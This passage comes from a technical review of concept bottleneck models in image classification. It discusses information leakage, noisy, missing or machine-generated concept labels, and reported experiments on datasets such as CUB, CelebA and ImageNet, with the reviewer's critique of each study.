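| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Plain CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The robot-arm results support the argument well. The plain CBM retained most of the hidden information that an ordinary network did, along with information about the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. On CUB, the plain CBM leaked as much as the ordinary network, but neither leaked much. The improvement from 3.8% to 2.4% is uncertain because the standard deviations are about one percentage point.

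The robot-arm results also show that a true bottleneck can lower accuracy. When the penalty had removed all the hidden information, the model identified only a quarter of the shapes. Stochastic and autoregressive CBMs, whose label predictors receive hard bits, scored almost the same, at 24.2%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop should not count against a model, because the higher accuracy depended on information outside the concepts.

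Another penalty appears to avoid this loss of accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* limits how much information the concepts hold about the image, and reports both less leakage and higher accuracy on CUB. ProbCBM's accuracy, for example, rose from 71.8% to 74.1%. This is compatible with the earlier result. CUB's species-level labels make the concepts nearly sufficient for the task, so discarding other information can reduce overfitting without removing anything essential, but a penalty on leakage can't make up for a missing concept when the task depends on it.

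### The case for benign leakage

Concept vocabularies are normally incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga starts from that limitation and proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. A model that has to tell crows from ravens without the concept "large", for example, must get information about size in some other way or guess.

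The proposal divides each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into two parts. The part C̄ᵢ carries the named concept, and an intervention changes it. The remainder Rᵢ carries anything else. Leakage is benign if it satisfies two conditions:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the remainders to hold all the information about the species that is in the image but not in the named concepts. In the crow and raven example, the remainders must encode size. Localisation requires the named part of "black wings" to be as informative about the species as the true concept would be, given everything else in the bottleneck. If the remainder also revealed the colour of the wings, the named part would add nothing, and correcting it might not change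 the predicted species.

These are conditions on the representation, and they do not guarantee that the label predictor will use it well. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a term to the training loss. For each training image, the model sets all the named concepts to their true values, leaves the remainders as they are, and computes the species loss:

L_int = average of −log P(y | all named concepts set to their true values)

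For a label predictor flexible enough to use its inputs optimally, the lowest possible value of this loss is the uncertainty that remains about the species given the concepts and the remainders. That equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so the model can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. If a bird is equally likely to be a crow or a raven given its named concepts, H(Y | C) is 1 bit. A remainder that encodes size reduces this uncertainty to zero.

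This derivation assumes that interventions are localised, so it cannot show that training will produce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it does because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and when the true concepts are available in fixed positions, using them is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. Independent training is the extreme case of this loss, since its label predictor learns only from true concepts. The random interventions used to train concept embedding models and ProbCBM approximate it.

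### The experiment with 22 concepts

The main test used CUB-Incomplete, the reduced dataset with 22 concepts. The non-leaky model was an independently trained CBM with a linear label predictor. The leaky model, a hybrid CBM, added 500 unnamed units to the same 22 concepts and fed them all into a linear label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it jointly, with the additional loss weighted at 5.

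| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with the additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Shared top-five inputs per species | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The last row compares label predictors. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights and counted how many also appeared in an independent CBM's list. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45 on average. The hybrid model shared 4.31 with an independent one, although its five came from 522 inputs. A hybrid model trained without the additional loss shared only 2.01.

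The hybrid model also responded to corrections, and its area under the intervention curve was larger than the independent CBM's. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM was with all 22 concepts correct. The unnamed units must therefore have supplied information that the 22 concepts did not.

Among the other leaky models, concept embedding models trained with random interventions, ProbCBM, and hybrid models with few unnamed units responded to corrections about as well as the independent CBM, or better. Joint CBMs with logits, hybrid models with many unnamed units, and concept embedding models trained without random interventions hardly responded until Espinosa Zarlenga added the new loss. With all 112 concepts, all of these models responded, though some only slightly. Leakage therefore does not always prevent useful interventions, but it is more likely to when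 the vocabulary is incomplete.

ProbCBM probably responds well to corrections more because it learned from its anchors during training than because leaked information survives the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation groups it with concept embedding models, in which a correction replaces one image-dependent vector with another and so preserves leaked information. But the anchors in the original ProbCBM are the same for every image, so correcting a concept erases whatever else its embedding carried. The other embeddings keep their leaked information until the user corrects them too. Once all 22 concepts are corrected, the label predictor has only those concepts to work with.

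Other datasets gave similar results, with some limits. On a version of AwA2 with nine of its 85 attributes, the additional loss made joint CBMs more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but their accuracy fell as corrections were applied. These models have no unnamed units, so corrections overwrite the numbers that contain the leaked information. On SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to stop them from memorising the images.

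### What the comparison can miss

The advantage of leakage is less clear when we consider what causes the 47.6%. Parisini and colleagues found that a label predictor given the true values of 22 CUB concepts could identify 83.6% of the birds. Their predictor had several layers, so a linear one might do worse. Still, missing concepts seem to explain only part of the independent model's errors. Much of the rest probably comes from giving wrongly predicted concepts to a label predictor trained only on true ones. The unnamed units can compensate for both problems, but better concept predictions would also help with the second, without any leakage.

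Concept ROC-AUC cannot detect a hidden code. In the example with four species, both black-winged species have higher outputs than both pale-winged ones, so the ROC-AUC is 1 despite the leakage. In the hybrid model, the measure also does not cover the 500 unnamed units. The similar values of 93.7% and 93.9% show that leakage did not make the named concepts less accurate, but they do not measure how much the answer depends on those concepts.

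The overlap between the top-five lists comes closer to answering that question. Five inputs chosen at random from 522 would share an average of only about 0.05 inputs with another model's list, so 4.31 is strong evidence that the label predictor gives the named concepts large weights. But the unnamed units could still contribute more in total through many small weights. Suppose each of the five top concepts adds 2 to a species' score and each of the 500 unnamed units adds 0.04. The top-five list would contain only named concepts, but they would contribute 10 and the unnamed units 20. The published comparison reports only the overlap, although with a linear label predictor it would be easy to calculate both totals for each bird and show them to the user.

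Intervention curves have a different weakness. When a person supplies a concept, the model discards its own prediction of that concept, so the curve mainly tests whether the label predictor can use correct values. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the new loss but no concept loss, overwriting some of its units with true concept values during training. The network became responsive to corrections, and its units predicted the corresponding concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%. Espinosa Zarlenga reasonably presents this as evidence that the loss encourages localisation, but it also means that a model can respond to corrections even when its displayed concepts are much less reliable than those of a CBM.

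### Partial explanations

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an incomplete set of concepts limits the explanations of every model, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is true of explaining why a bird belongs to a species. If size distinguishes ravens from crows and "large" is not among the concepts, neither kind of model can include size in its explanation.

However, leakage makes the model's own answers harder to explain. Without leakage, the concept values completely determine the answer. A user can repeat the calculation, see that crow and raven get the same score, and learn that the model cannot tell them apart. The leaky model may confidently answer "raven" for one bird and "crow" for another even though both have the same 22 concept values. It will probably be right more often, but the user cannot see why the answers differ or correct the reason if it is wrong.

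The difference matters more in medicine. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model encodes its guess about the spread in the number for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the guess. Localisation is meant to keep the guess in separate, unnamed units, which would solve that problem. But the doctor still would not know that the recommendation depends on a guess about whether the cancer has spread.

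Espinosa Zarlenga also sets two safety concerns aside. One is that the leaked information may reflect a shortcut, such as a background that happens to appear with a species. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but regards it as a general problem of neural networks. That is a fair description of the cause, but a strict bottleneck limits which shortcuts can reach the label predictor, while 500 unnamed units let them through in a form that no user can inspect.

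Leakage can also be harmful when the model receives images unlike those it was trained on. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied corrections on such images and identified a weakness in leading models that they call leakage poisoning. Even when a person supplies the right concepts, the leaked information still comes from the unfamiliar image and can spoil the answer. The comparison with 22 concepts used ordinary CUB test images, so it doesn't show whether benign leakage would remain benign on unfamiliar ones.

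### What the two sides dispute

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that ordinary CBMs leak, that incomplete vocabularies encourage leakage, that removing it can make a model less accurate, and that uncontrolled leakage can ruin interventions. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate unnamed variable for useful information outside the vocabulary, to keep that information out of the named representations. This is close to the hybrid model that Espinosa Zarlenga defends.

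Researchers disagree about what to do when better concepts are unavailable. Parisini and colleagues consider a task unsuited to a concept-based approach with the available data if even a flexible label predictor cannot do it from the true concepts. They say some leakage may be acceptable in some uses, but warn that unnamed channels can turn a CBM into an ordinary network. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no good reason to prefer the less accurate model if the leaky one offers the same concepts and responds to corrections. That argument is strong for a birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species, but weaker for a doctor who has to justify a decision and so needs to know what the answer depends on.

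Leakage can raise accuracy on familiar images, but that accuracy doesn't show what happens when the leaked information is wrong. A better test would change the image without changing the named concepts, for example by placing each bird against a background typical of another species. If the hybrid model then did worse than the independent one even after a user had corrected every concept, its unnamed units would be causing errors that the user could not fix.

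## Concept labels that are weak, missing or wrong

Even with a complete vocabulary, leakage can occur if the concept labels have too little influence on training. In joint training, the weight λ sets that influence, so a model trained with a low λ can fit the labels poorly even when they are all present and correct. Labels can also be missing or wrong because annotators skipped most images or made mistakes. Task accuracy can stay high under several of these faults, and only some of them raise the model's concept uncertainty.

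### Swapping concept predictors between models

Two models may classify every image correctly even if the concept labeled "red" represents different things in each. The swap test of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez can detect this. The test pairs each model's concept predictor with the label predictors of the other models, so five separately trained CBMs give 20 mismatched pairs.

Each of their artificial images shows one shape, and ten concepts describe its form, colour, size and position. The five classes depend on form and colour, and guessing gives about 20% accuracy. All models used joint training.

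| λ | Intact model | After the swap | Agreement with true concepts | Label predictor given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

At λ = 0.01, the concepts match the true labels about half the time, as random guesses would. A predictor that always output "absent" would do better, at 60%, because each image has four of the ten concepts. When a person corrects every concept, accuracy falls from 99.6% to 23.3% (last column). Results after the swap varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, probably because a few models had learned similar codes by chance.

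On CUB, with λ = 1, the swap lowered accuracy by only 0.49 points on average, from 70.7% to 70.2%. One of the five concept predictors was weaker than the rest and scored about 67% with every label predictor, including its own. Accuracy therefore depended on the quality of the concept predictor and very little on whether the two parts had been trained together. But the researchers lowered λ only on the shapes, so the CUB result applies only to strong supervision.

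To discourage private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one concept predictor with five label predictors at once, so that a code that helps only one of them has little effect on the average loss. Linear label predictors with identical inputs would end up with the same weights, so training sets a random 20% of the concept values to zero separately for each. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%. At λ = 0.01, accuracy reached only 27.1%, and agreement with the true concepts stayed near 53%. A further penalty on using unreliable concepts added about two points on the shapes but lowered accuracy on CUB from 71.4% to 69.2%. If the concept labels are reliable enough, setting λ to 1 works far better.

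### Why a low weight differs from few labels

Lowering λ, the weight on the concept loss, has a different effect from removing concept labels. In sequential training, the concept predictor minimises the concept loss alone, so multiplying that loss by 0.01 doesn't change which predictor is best. Deleting 99% of the labels, however, removes most of what the predictor could learn from.

In joint training, a low λ means that the loss barely penalises misuse of any concept on any image. At λ = 0.01, outputting 0.5 for a concept that is plainly present adds only 0.007 to the loss. When few images are labelled but the labels have full weight, the same output adds 0.69 on a labelled image and nothing on an unlabelled one. The labelled images still tie the concept's name to the property, and the difficulty is extending that link to the unlabelled images. The experiment with shapes does not measure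 how well a CBM can do this.

### Learning from a few labelled images

In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied datasets in which every image has a task label but only a few have concept labels. For each image without concept labels, their method finds the most similar labelled images and averages their concept labels, giving closer images more weight. If the three nearest images are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. If the first two are labelled as having a black tail and the third as not having one, the unlabelled image gets an estimated label of 0.86 for "black tail".

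The model makes a second estimate from the image itself by comparing the concept's embedding with the image features at each position, averaging the similarities and applying a threshold. The training loss penalises differences between the two estimates. Hu and colleagues intend this to tie each concept to the right part of the image. However, the average covers all positions, so a strong match with the background counts as much as a match with the tail. Their evidence on location is saliency maps for individual images.

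The table compares the full method with a concept embedding model trained only on the neighbours' labels. Each cell gives concept accuracy, then task accuracy.

| Data | Images with concept labels | Neighbours' labels alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | One per species | 82.4% / 59.4% | 89.0% / 66.7% |
| CUB | 20% | 86.8% / 67.6% | 92.1% / 70.1% |
| Skin lesions | One per class | 62.8% / 66.1% | 66.6% / 66.8% |
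| Skin lesions | 20% | 73.0% / 66.8% | 76.5% / 74.6% |

With all concept labels, a concept embedding model reached 96.4% and 79.8% on CUB, and 77.2% and 75.9% on skin lesions. The skin lesion result is more impressive because a fifth of the labels gave almost the same accuracy as the full set.

CUB is a poor test of how well a method handles missing labels. All images of a species share the same concept labels, and the method is given the species of every training image. Copying the labels from one labelled image per species would therefore fill in every missing label without error. This would not work for lesions, because lesions of the same class can have different findings.

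Concept accuracy is also a weak guide here because most concepts are absent from most birds. With one labelled image per species, a plain CBM trained on the neighbours' labels got 83.1% of the concepts right but only 5.5% of the species.

Copying labels from neighbours is most likely to mislabel unusual birds, for which checking the tail separately matters most. For example, a crow with a white tail resembles other crows, so it receives their label, "black tail".

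### Leaving unannotated concepts out of the loss

A simpler approach is to train only on the labels that exist. A masked loss multiplies each concept's penalty by mⱼ, which is 1 if concept j has an annotation for this image and 0 if it does not:

L = Σⱼ mⱼ · L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

If a model gives "black tail" a probability of 0.9 for an image without that annotation, treating the missing label as "absent" adds a penalty of −ln 0.1 = 2.3, while the masked loss adds nothing. If annotators mark a visible black tail in only 40% of the images that show one, and the rest get false zeros, the output that minimizes the unmasked loss for a clearly visible black tail is 0.4. This rounds to 0, so the model predicts "absent" every time.

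Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the two treatments on ImageNet with a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts. An object detector supplied the labels, checking each training image only for the concepts listed for its class. If "grass" was not on a class's list, the usual treatment counted every image of that class as having no grass.

In a check of 453 image–concept pairs, people judged 90.7% of the detector's positive labels to be right. They also judged 72.9% of a sample of concepts outside the lists to be present. Shi and colleagues drew that sample from concepts with high outputs, so the 72.9% figure does not show that most unannotated concepts are present. But labelling a present concept as zero does the most harm when its output is high, because the penalty grows with the output. Training on these false zeros teaches the model to suppress concepts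 it has recognised correctly.

Task accuracy hardly differed, at 81.9% with zeros and 81.4% with masking, even though the masked model scored an average of 106 more unlisted concepts per image above 0.5. Some of those outputs are surely false, since masking leaves nothing to correct them. When the researchers deleted all concepts outside the list for the image's true class, accuracy rose to 86.5% for the model trained on zeros and fell to 80.9% for the masked one. This deletion can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, but the result suggests that the unlisted concepts carried some useful evidence in the masked model and mostly reduced accuracy in the other. Shi and colleagues recommend masking when annotations are incomplete.

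Masking still needs some confirmed absences. If annotators record only the concepts they see, a model that predicts "present" for everything has a perfect masked loss. Masking also cannot correct for a biased choice of what to annotate. In the knee X-ray study, radiologists graded most concepts only in patients with definite arthritis. Masking would avoid treating the missing grades as zeros, but the model would still learn those concepts without healthy patients.

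### What wrong labels do to a model

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of label errors by flipping each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. The table shows their results on CUB.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Task accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
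| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of labels flipped, overall concept accuracy was 85.4%, but the errors were concentrated in the about 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average. The model was right about these concepts 39.6% of the time and about the others 98.6% of the time.

Rarity probably explains much of this. Suppose 10% of birds have a concept. After 40% of the labels flip, 60% of the birds with the concept and 40% of those without it are labeled "present", which is 42% of all images. The best possible output for a bird with the concept is then 0.6, and a network that separates the two groups imperfectly will often output less than 0.5. Such concepts also matter most for the task, since in 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all among the damaged ones.

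Concept uncertainty helped find the damage when the label noise was moderate. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting the five concepts with the highest entropy raised task accuracy from about 50% to 71.2%, while correcting five random concepts raised it to 56.2%. With 40% flipped, task accuracy was only 10.7% even after the ten concepts with the highest entropy were corrected. Park and colleagues found that entropy rose with the damage among the affected concepts but had no consistent relation to it among the other concepts.

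They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It added 4.7 points of task accuracy without noise, 3.9 at 20% noise and 1.0 at 40%, so it seems to be a general improvement more than a remedy for bad labels. Stochastic, energy-based and autoregressive CBMs, as well as concept embedding models, all lost concept and task accuracy as noise increased.

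More data can help when labels are flipped at random, as long as fewer than half are flipped, because the correct label remains the more common one. But if annotators call the red wings of one species brown in every photograph, more data will only reinforce the mistake.

### Treating a label as a preference

Cross-entropy, the usual concept loss, treats every label as correct. Penaloza and colleagues replaced it with a loss that assumes only that the label in the dataset is better than a value drawn from the model's own prediction. They adapted this loss from preference optimisation, a family of methods for learning from comparisons between answers. During training, the model draws a 0 or 1 for each concept, and the loss pushes it towards the label, as cross-entropy would, only if the draw differs from the label.

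Let p be the probability the model gives to the label. Cross-entropy pushes with strength 1 − p. The new loss pushes with the same strength, but only when the draw differs from the label. This happens with probability 1 − p, so the average push is (1 − p)².

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort this gradient less than they distort the gradient of cross-entropy. The proof is less informative than it sounds, because multiplying cross-entropy by one half would also satisfy the inequality. Comparing the probabilities that each loss leads the model to predict is more useful. Say 20% of the labels for a group of similar images are wrong and the model cannot tell which. If q is the predicted probability of the correct value, the average gradient of cross-entropy is zero when 0.8(1 − q) = 0.2q, at q = 0.80. The average gradient of the new loss is zero when 0.8(1 − q)² = 0.2q²,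 at q = 0.67. Both outputs round to the right value, but the new loss leaves the model less certain than the labels warrant. Some of the extra uncertainty may therefore come from the formula and not from the image.

The experiments provide better support. In one, the researchers changed labels within a group, for instance from red wings to brown, which resembles a real annotator's mistake more than a random flip does. These are the results for jointly trained CBMs on CUB.

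| Groups altered | Loss | Task accuracy | Concept ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 75.3% | 0.937 |
| None | Preference | 80.0% | 0.952 |
| 40% | Cross-entropy | 68.2% | 0.652 |
| 40% | Preference | 78.0% | 0.695 |

The preference loss did better in every row, including without added noise. But its robustness was mostly in task accuracy. With 40% of the groups altered, accuracy fell by two points, while the concepts lost most of their ability to separate birds with a property from birds without it. The label predictor must have used other information in the concept values, much as in the experiment with a low λ. A developer who watched only task accuracy would conclude the noise had done little harm.

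Penaloza and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty rises when random blocks hide parts of a bird. It rose fairly consistently in CBMs trained with either loss. The difference between the two losses was modest overall, though cross-entropy concentrated the increases in a few concepts. ProbCBM's uncertainty changed little and seemed to fluctuate at random.

This conflicts with the occlusion test by Kim and colleagues, in which ProbCBM did best. One study measured uncertainty by the product of a concept's variances and the other by their geometric mean, but this is unlikely to explain the conflict because the two measures always rise and fall together. The training may matter more, since Penaloza and colleagues trained ProbCBM jointly for their main comparisons, whereas Kim and colleagues trained it sequentially. A warning signal that depends on such details needs checking before anyone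 relies on it. ProbCBM was also extremely sensitive to flipped labels, with its concept ROC-AUC on CUB falling by about half, to a level close to guessing.

### Annotators who are unsure

Some labels are uncertain because the annotator could not tell which answer was right. The workers who labelled CUB marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but the standard processing discards most of this information.

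The workers' certainty marks are worth keeping. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave three language models the attributes that workers had ticked for a bird and asked them to choose among seven species. Adding the certainty marks raised the macro-F1 score, which balances missed and false identifications across species, by 4.6 to 7.4 points.

Turning such marks into probabilities is harder. A worker who marks a bill as "probably" dagger-shaped may mean 60% or 90%, and the remaining probability may belong to one similar shape or be spread over all the others. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, showed that the way the marks are converted can greatly change how much correcting a concept helps. They therefore asked 89 people to state their own probabilities for all 28 groups of CUB concepts on two photographs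 each, which produced 4,984 annotations. Judged against the species-level labels, most people were reasonably well calibrated, but they gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, and many answers were exactly 0% or 100%.

When Collins and colleagues entered these probabilities as corrections, some fixed a wrong species prediction and others made a right one wrong. Both happened even when a simulated helper with access to the right answers chose which concept to ask about. About half of the photographs were ones that the models tended to misclassify, so the figures may overstate the problem for ordinary images. Training on uncertain labels improved how the models handled uncertain corrections, but too much uncertainty in training made them worse.

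A person who is 70% sure that a concept is present can enter 0.7 as a correction in a plain CBM. ProbCBM's anchors allow only "present" or "absent", so the same person has to answer "present" as if they were certain.

### Which faults appear as uncertainty

A probabilistic concept layer learns to be uncertain when images that look alike to the network have different labels, so only faults that create such conflicts can show up in its output. The table applies this rule to a single model. The rule follows from how the models learn, but nobody has tested every row directly.

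| Fault | Labels of similar images | Effect on concept uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Conflict | Rises |
| The same mistake for a whole species | Agree | None |
| Gaps entered as "absent" for some images | Conflict | Rises |
| Gaps entered as "absent" for a whole class | Agree | None |
| Labels copied from similar images | Agree | None |
| Doubtful annotations, kept as probabilities | Conflict or lie between 0 and 1 | Rises |
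| Doubtful annotations, after a majority vote | Agree | None |
| Low λ in joint training | Correct but nearly ignored | Unrelated to the named concept |

Even when the uncertainty rises, it may mislead users about its cause. A model trained on randomly flipped concept labels can be unsure about a wing in full view. A user would then look for a fault in the photograph, when the fault is in the training labels.

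Comparing several separately trained models can reveal more, unless they have all learned the same mistake. If a low λ has led each model to use its concept outputs as a private code, those outputs will disagree. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found a smaller disagreement of this kind on CUB even at λ = 1. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five concept predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. A user who saw only one of the four confident predictions would have had no reason to check the legs. The average is 0.52, so the total uncertainty is almost 1 bit, of which 0.68 bits come from disagreement. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

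## Concept labels written by vision-language models

Few datasets come with human concept labels, and labelling thousands of images for hundreds of concepts is expensive, especially when only a specialist can do it. Since about 2023, many researchers have replaced human annotators with vision-language models, which process images and text together. This makes CBMs possible for far more tasks. But a vision-language model can make the same mistake on every similar image. Consistent mistakes like this do not raise a CBM's concept uncertainty, whether the labels come from a model or a person.

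### From class names to concept scores

Researchers usually start by giving a language model the class names and asking which features would help to recognise each class. Some of the answers are unusable. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, list entries from published CUB vocabularies that a photograph of a bird cannot show, including a loud cry and a Mohs hardness of 10.

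CLIP then turns each image and phrase into vectors in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. A photograph of a crow might score 0.27 for "black wings" and 0.19 for "yellow belly". Because these scores vary within a narrow range, some methods subtract each concept's mean score over the training images and divide by the standard deviation. If "black wings" has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the crow's score becomes 2.

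Label-free CBMs, from 2023, train a concept predictor to reproduce these scores from the features of an image network, so the finished model can run without CLIP. Post-hoc CBMs, also from 2023, start with a trained network and keep it frozen. They use a separate set of images with concept labels to find a direction in the network's feature space for each concept. If the network is CLIP, CLIP can compute the direction from the concept's name, and the similarity scores then serve directly as the bottleneck. LaBo, another 2023 model, also uses CLIP's scores as its bottleneck.

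A later design, the vision-language-guided CBM (VLG-CBM), uses yes-or-no labels instead. They come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it.

### Comparing the labels with those of experts

Debole and colleagues tested these methods on three datasets that already had concept labels. Shapes3D consists of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. For CelebA, the models predicted a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes. The third dataset was CUB, with its usual 112 concepts. All models used the datasets' own concepts so that every machine label could be compared with a reference label.

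The table shows precision, then recall. Precision is the share of an annotator's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true answers that the annotator gives. Both are averages that give rare and common answers equal weight. The LLaVA used here is a small version of a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
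| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The researchers used reference labels to choose CLIP's cut-off between "present" and "absent" for each concept, which gave CLIP some advantage. They suspect all three annotators did badly on Shapes3D because its artificial scenes look unlike the annotators' training images.

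The high figures on CUB should be treated with caution because the labelling methods use the image's class. The prompt template for LLaVA includes the class name, and the standard VLG-CBM procedure searches an image only for concepts assigned to its class. The class determines every concept label in CUB, but gives little information about most concepts in the other two datasets. This may be why Grounding DINO reached 97% precision on CUB, even though the human workers' annotations often disagree with the species-level labels.

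### Good answers from poor concepts

The researchers then trained a CBM on each set of labels. To measure leakage, they sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the task label. They trained one linear classifier on the true value of the first concept and another on the model's prediction of it, and recorded how much better the second did. They repeated this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, then averaged the gaps, counting negative gaps as zero. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more leakage.

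Each cell below gives the task score (F1, which combines precision and recall), the concept score and the leakage.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels (plain CBM) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
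| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |

Task accuracy did not predict concept quality. On CelebA, every model with machine labels matched or beat the plain CBM at the task, but all had much worse concepts. On CUB, the label-free CBM was almost as accurate as the plain CBM, but its concept score was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the plain CBM. Models with better task scores tended to have better concepts on Shapes3D but worse ones on CelebA.

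The concept scores are puzzling because Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5, yet most of the machine-labelled models score far below that. This would mean that the models tend to rank images without a concept above images with it. The scores would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives the share of images that have the concept. On Shapes3D that share averages 0.12, because each scene has five of the 42 concepts. The plain CBM scores far higher than the others on either reading, but it has the advantage of being tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on.

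Low leakage on CUB does not show that concepts are clean either, because the true concepts almost identify the species and predicted concepts can hardly reveal more. A model that is bad at the task also tends to get a low leakage score, as LaBo does on CUB. This probably explains part of the 0.97 correlation between task score and leakage on that dataset.

The comparison may understate how accurate these methods are in normal use. The published versions for CUB used between 370 and more than 2,000 concepts and were more accurate at the task. Debole and colleagues suspect that larger vocabularies let more information about the label through the bottleneck. If so, the extra accuracy would not show that the concepts are better.

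### Why random words can work as concepts

A CBM can classify images accurately even when its concepts have nothing to do with the images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested a CBM with linear concept and label predictors on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. It reached over 85% accuracy with random strings of letters as its concepts, and also with terms from Roman law.

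Even meaningless concepts can preserve all the information an image network extracts from a photograph. Suppose the network describes the photograph by two numbers, a and b, and two concepts output a + b and a − b. The label predictor can recover a as half the sum of the outputs and b as half their difference, whatever the concepts are called. In general, two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the bottleneck restricts the model only if it has too few concepts or the label predictor may use only a few of them.

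Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but these tend to vary together. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of random concepts needed depends on the number of independent ways the features vary, which can be much smaller than the number of features. On CIFAR-100, CBMs with concepts from GPT-3 or other common sources did only marginally better than CBMs with the same number of random projections.

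Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step to the concept predictor, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. Using irrelevant concepts then lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. However, the model still classifies about 60% of the images correctly when the concepts are random strings, compared with 1% for guessing, so the concept layer still passes on much of the information even when the concept names are meaningless.

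They also propose a check that needs no training. For each image, it converts the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for legal terms and 4.57 for random strings, where the maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On CUB, it was 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes, not far below the 4.49 for legal terms. The check can help to reject an unsuitable vocabulary, but it cannot determine whether a high-scoring concept is in the image.

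Limiting the number of concepts per prediction also helps, unless the labels encode the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* replaced VLG-CBM's concepts on CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network using only one or two concepts per prediction. The annotator searches for a concept only in images of the classes to which that concept is assigned, so a concept assigned to one species is almost a label for that species. When the annotator searched every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts.

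### Random and systematic mistakes

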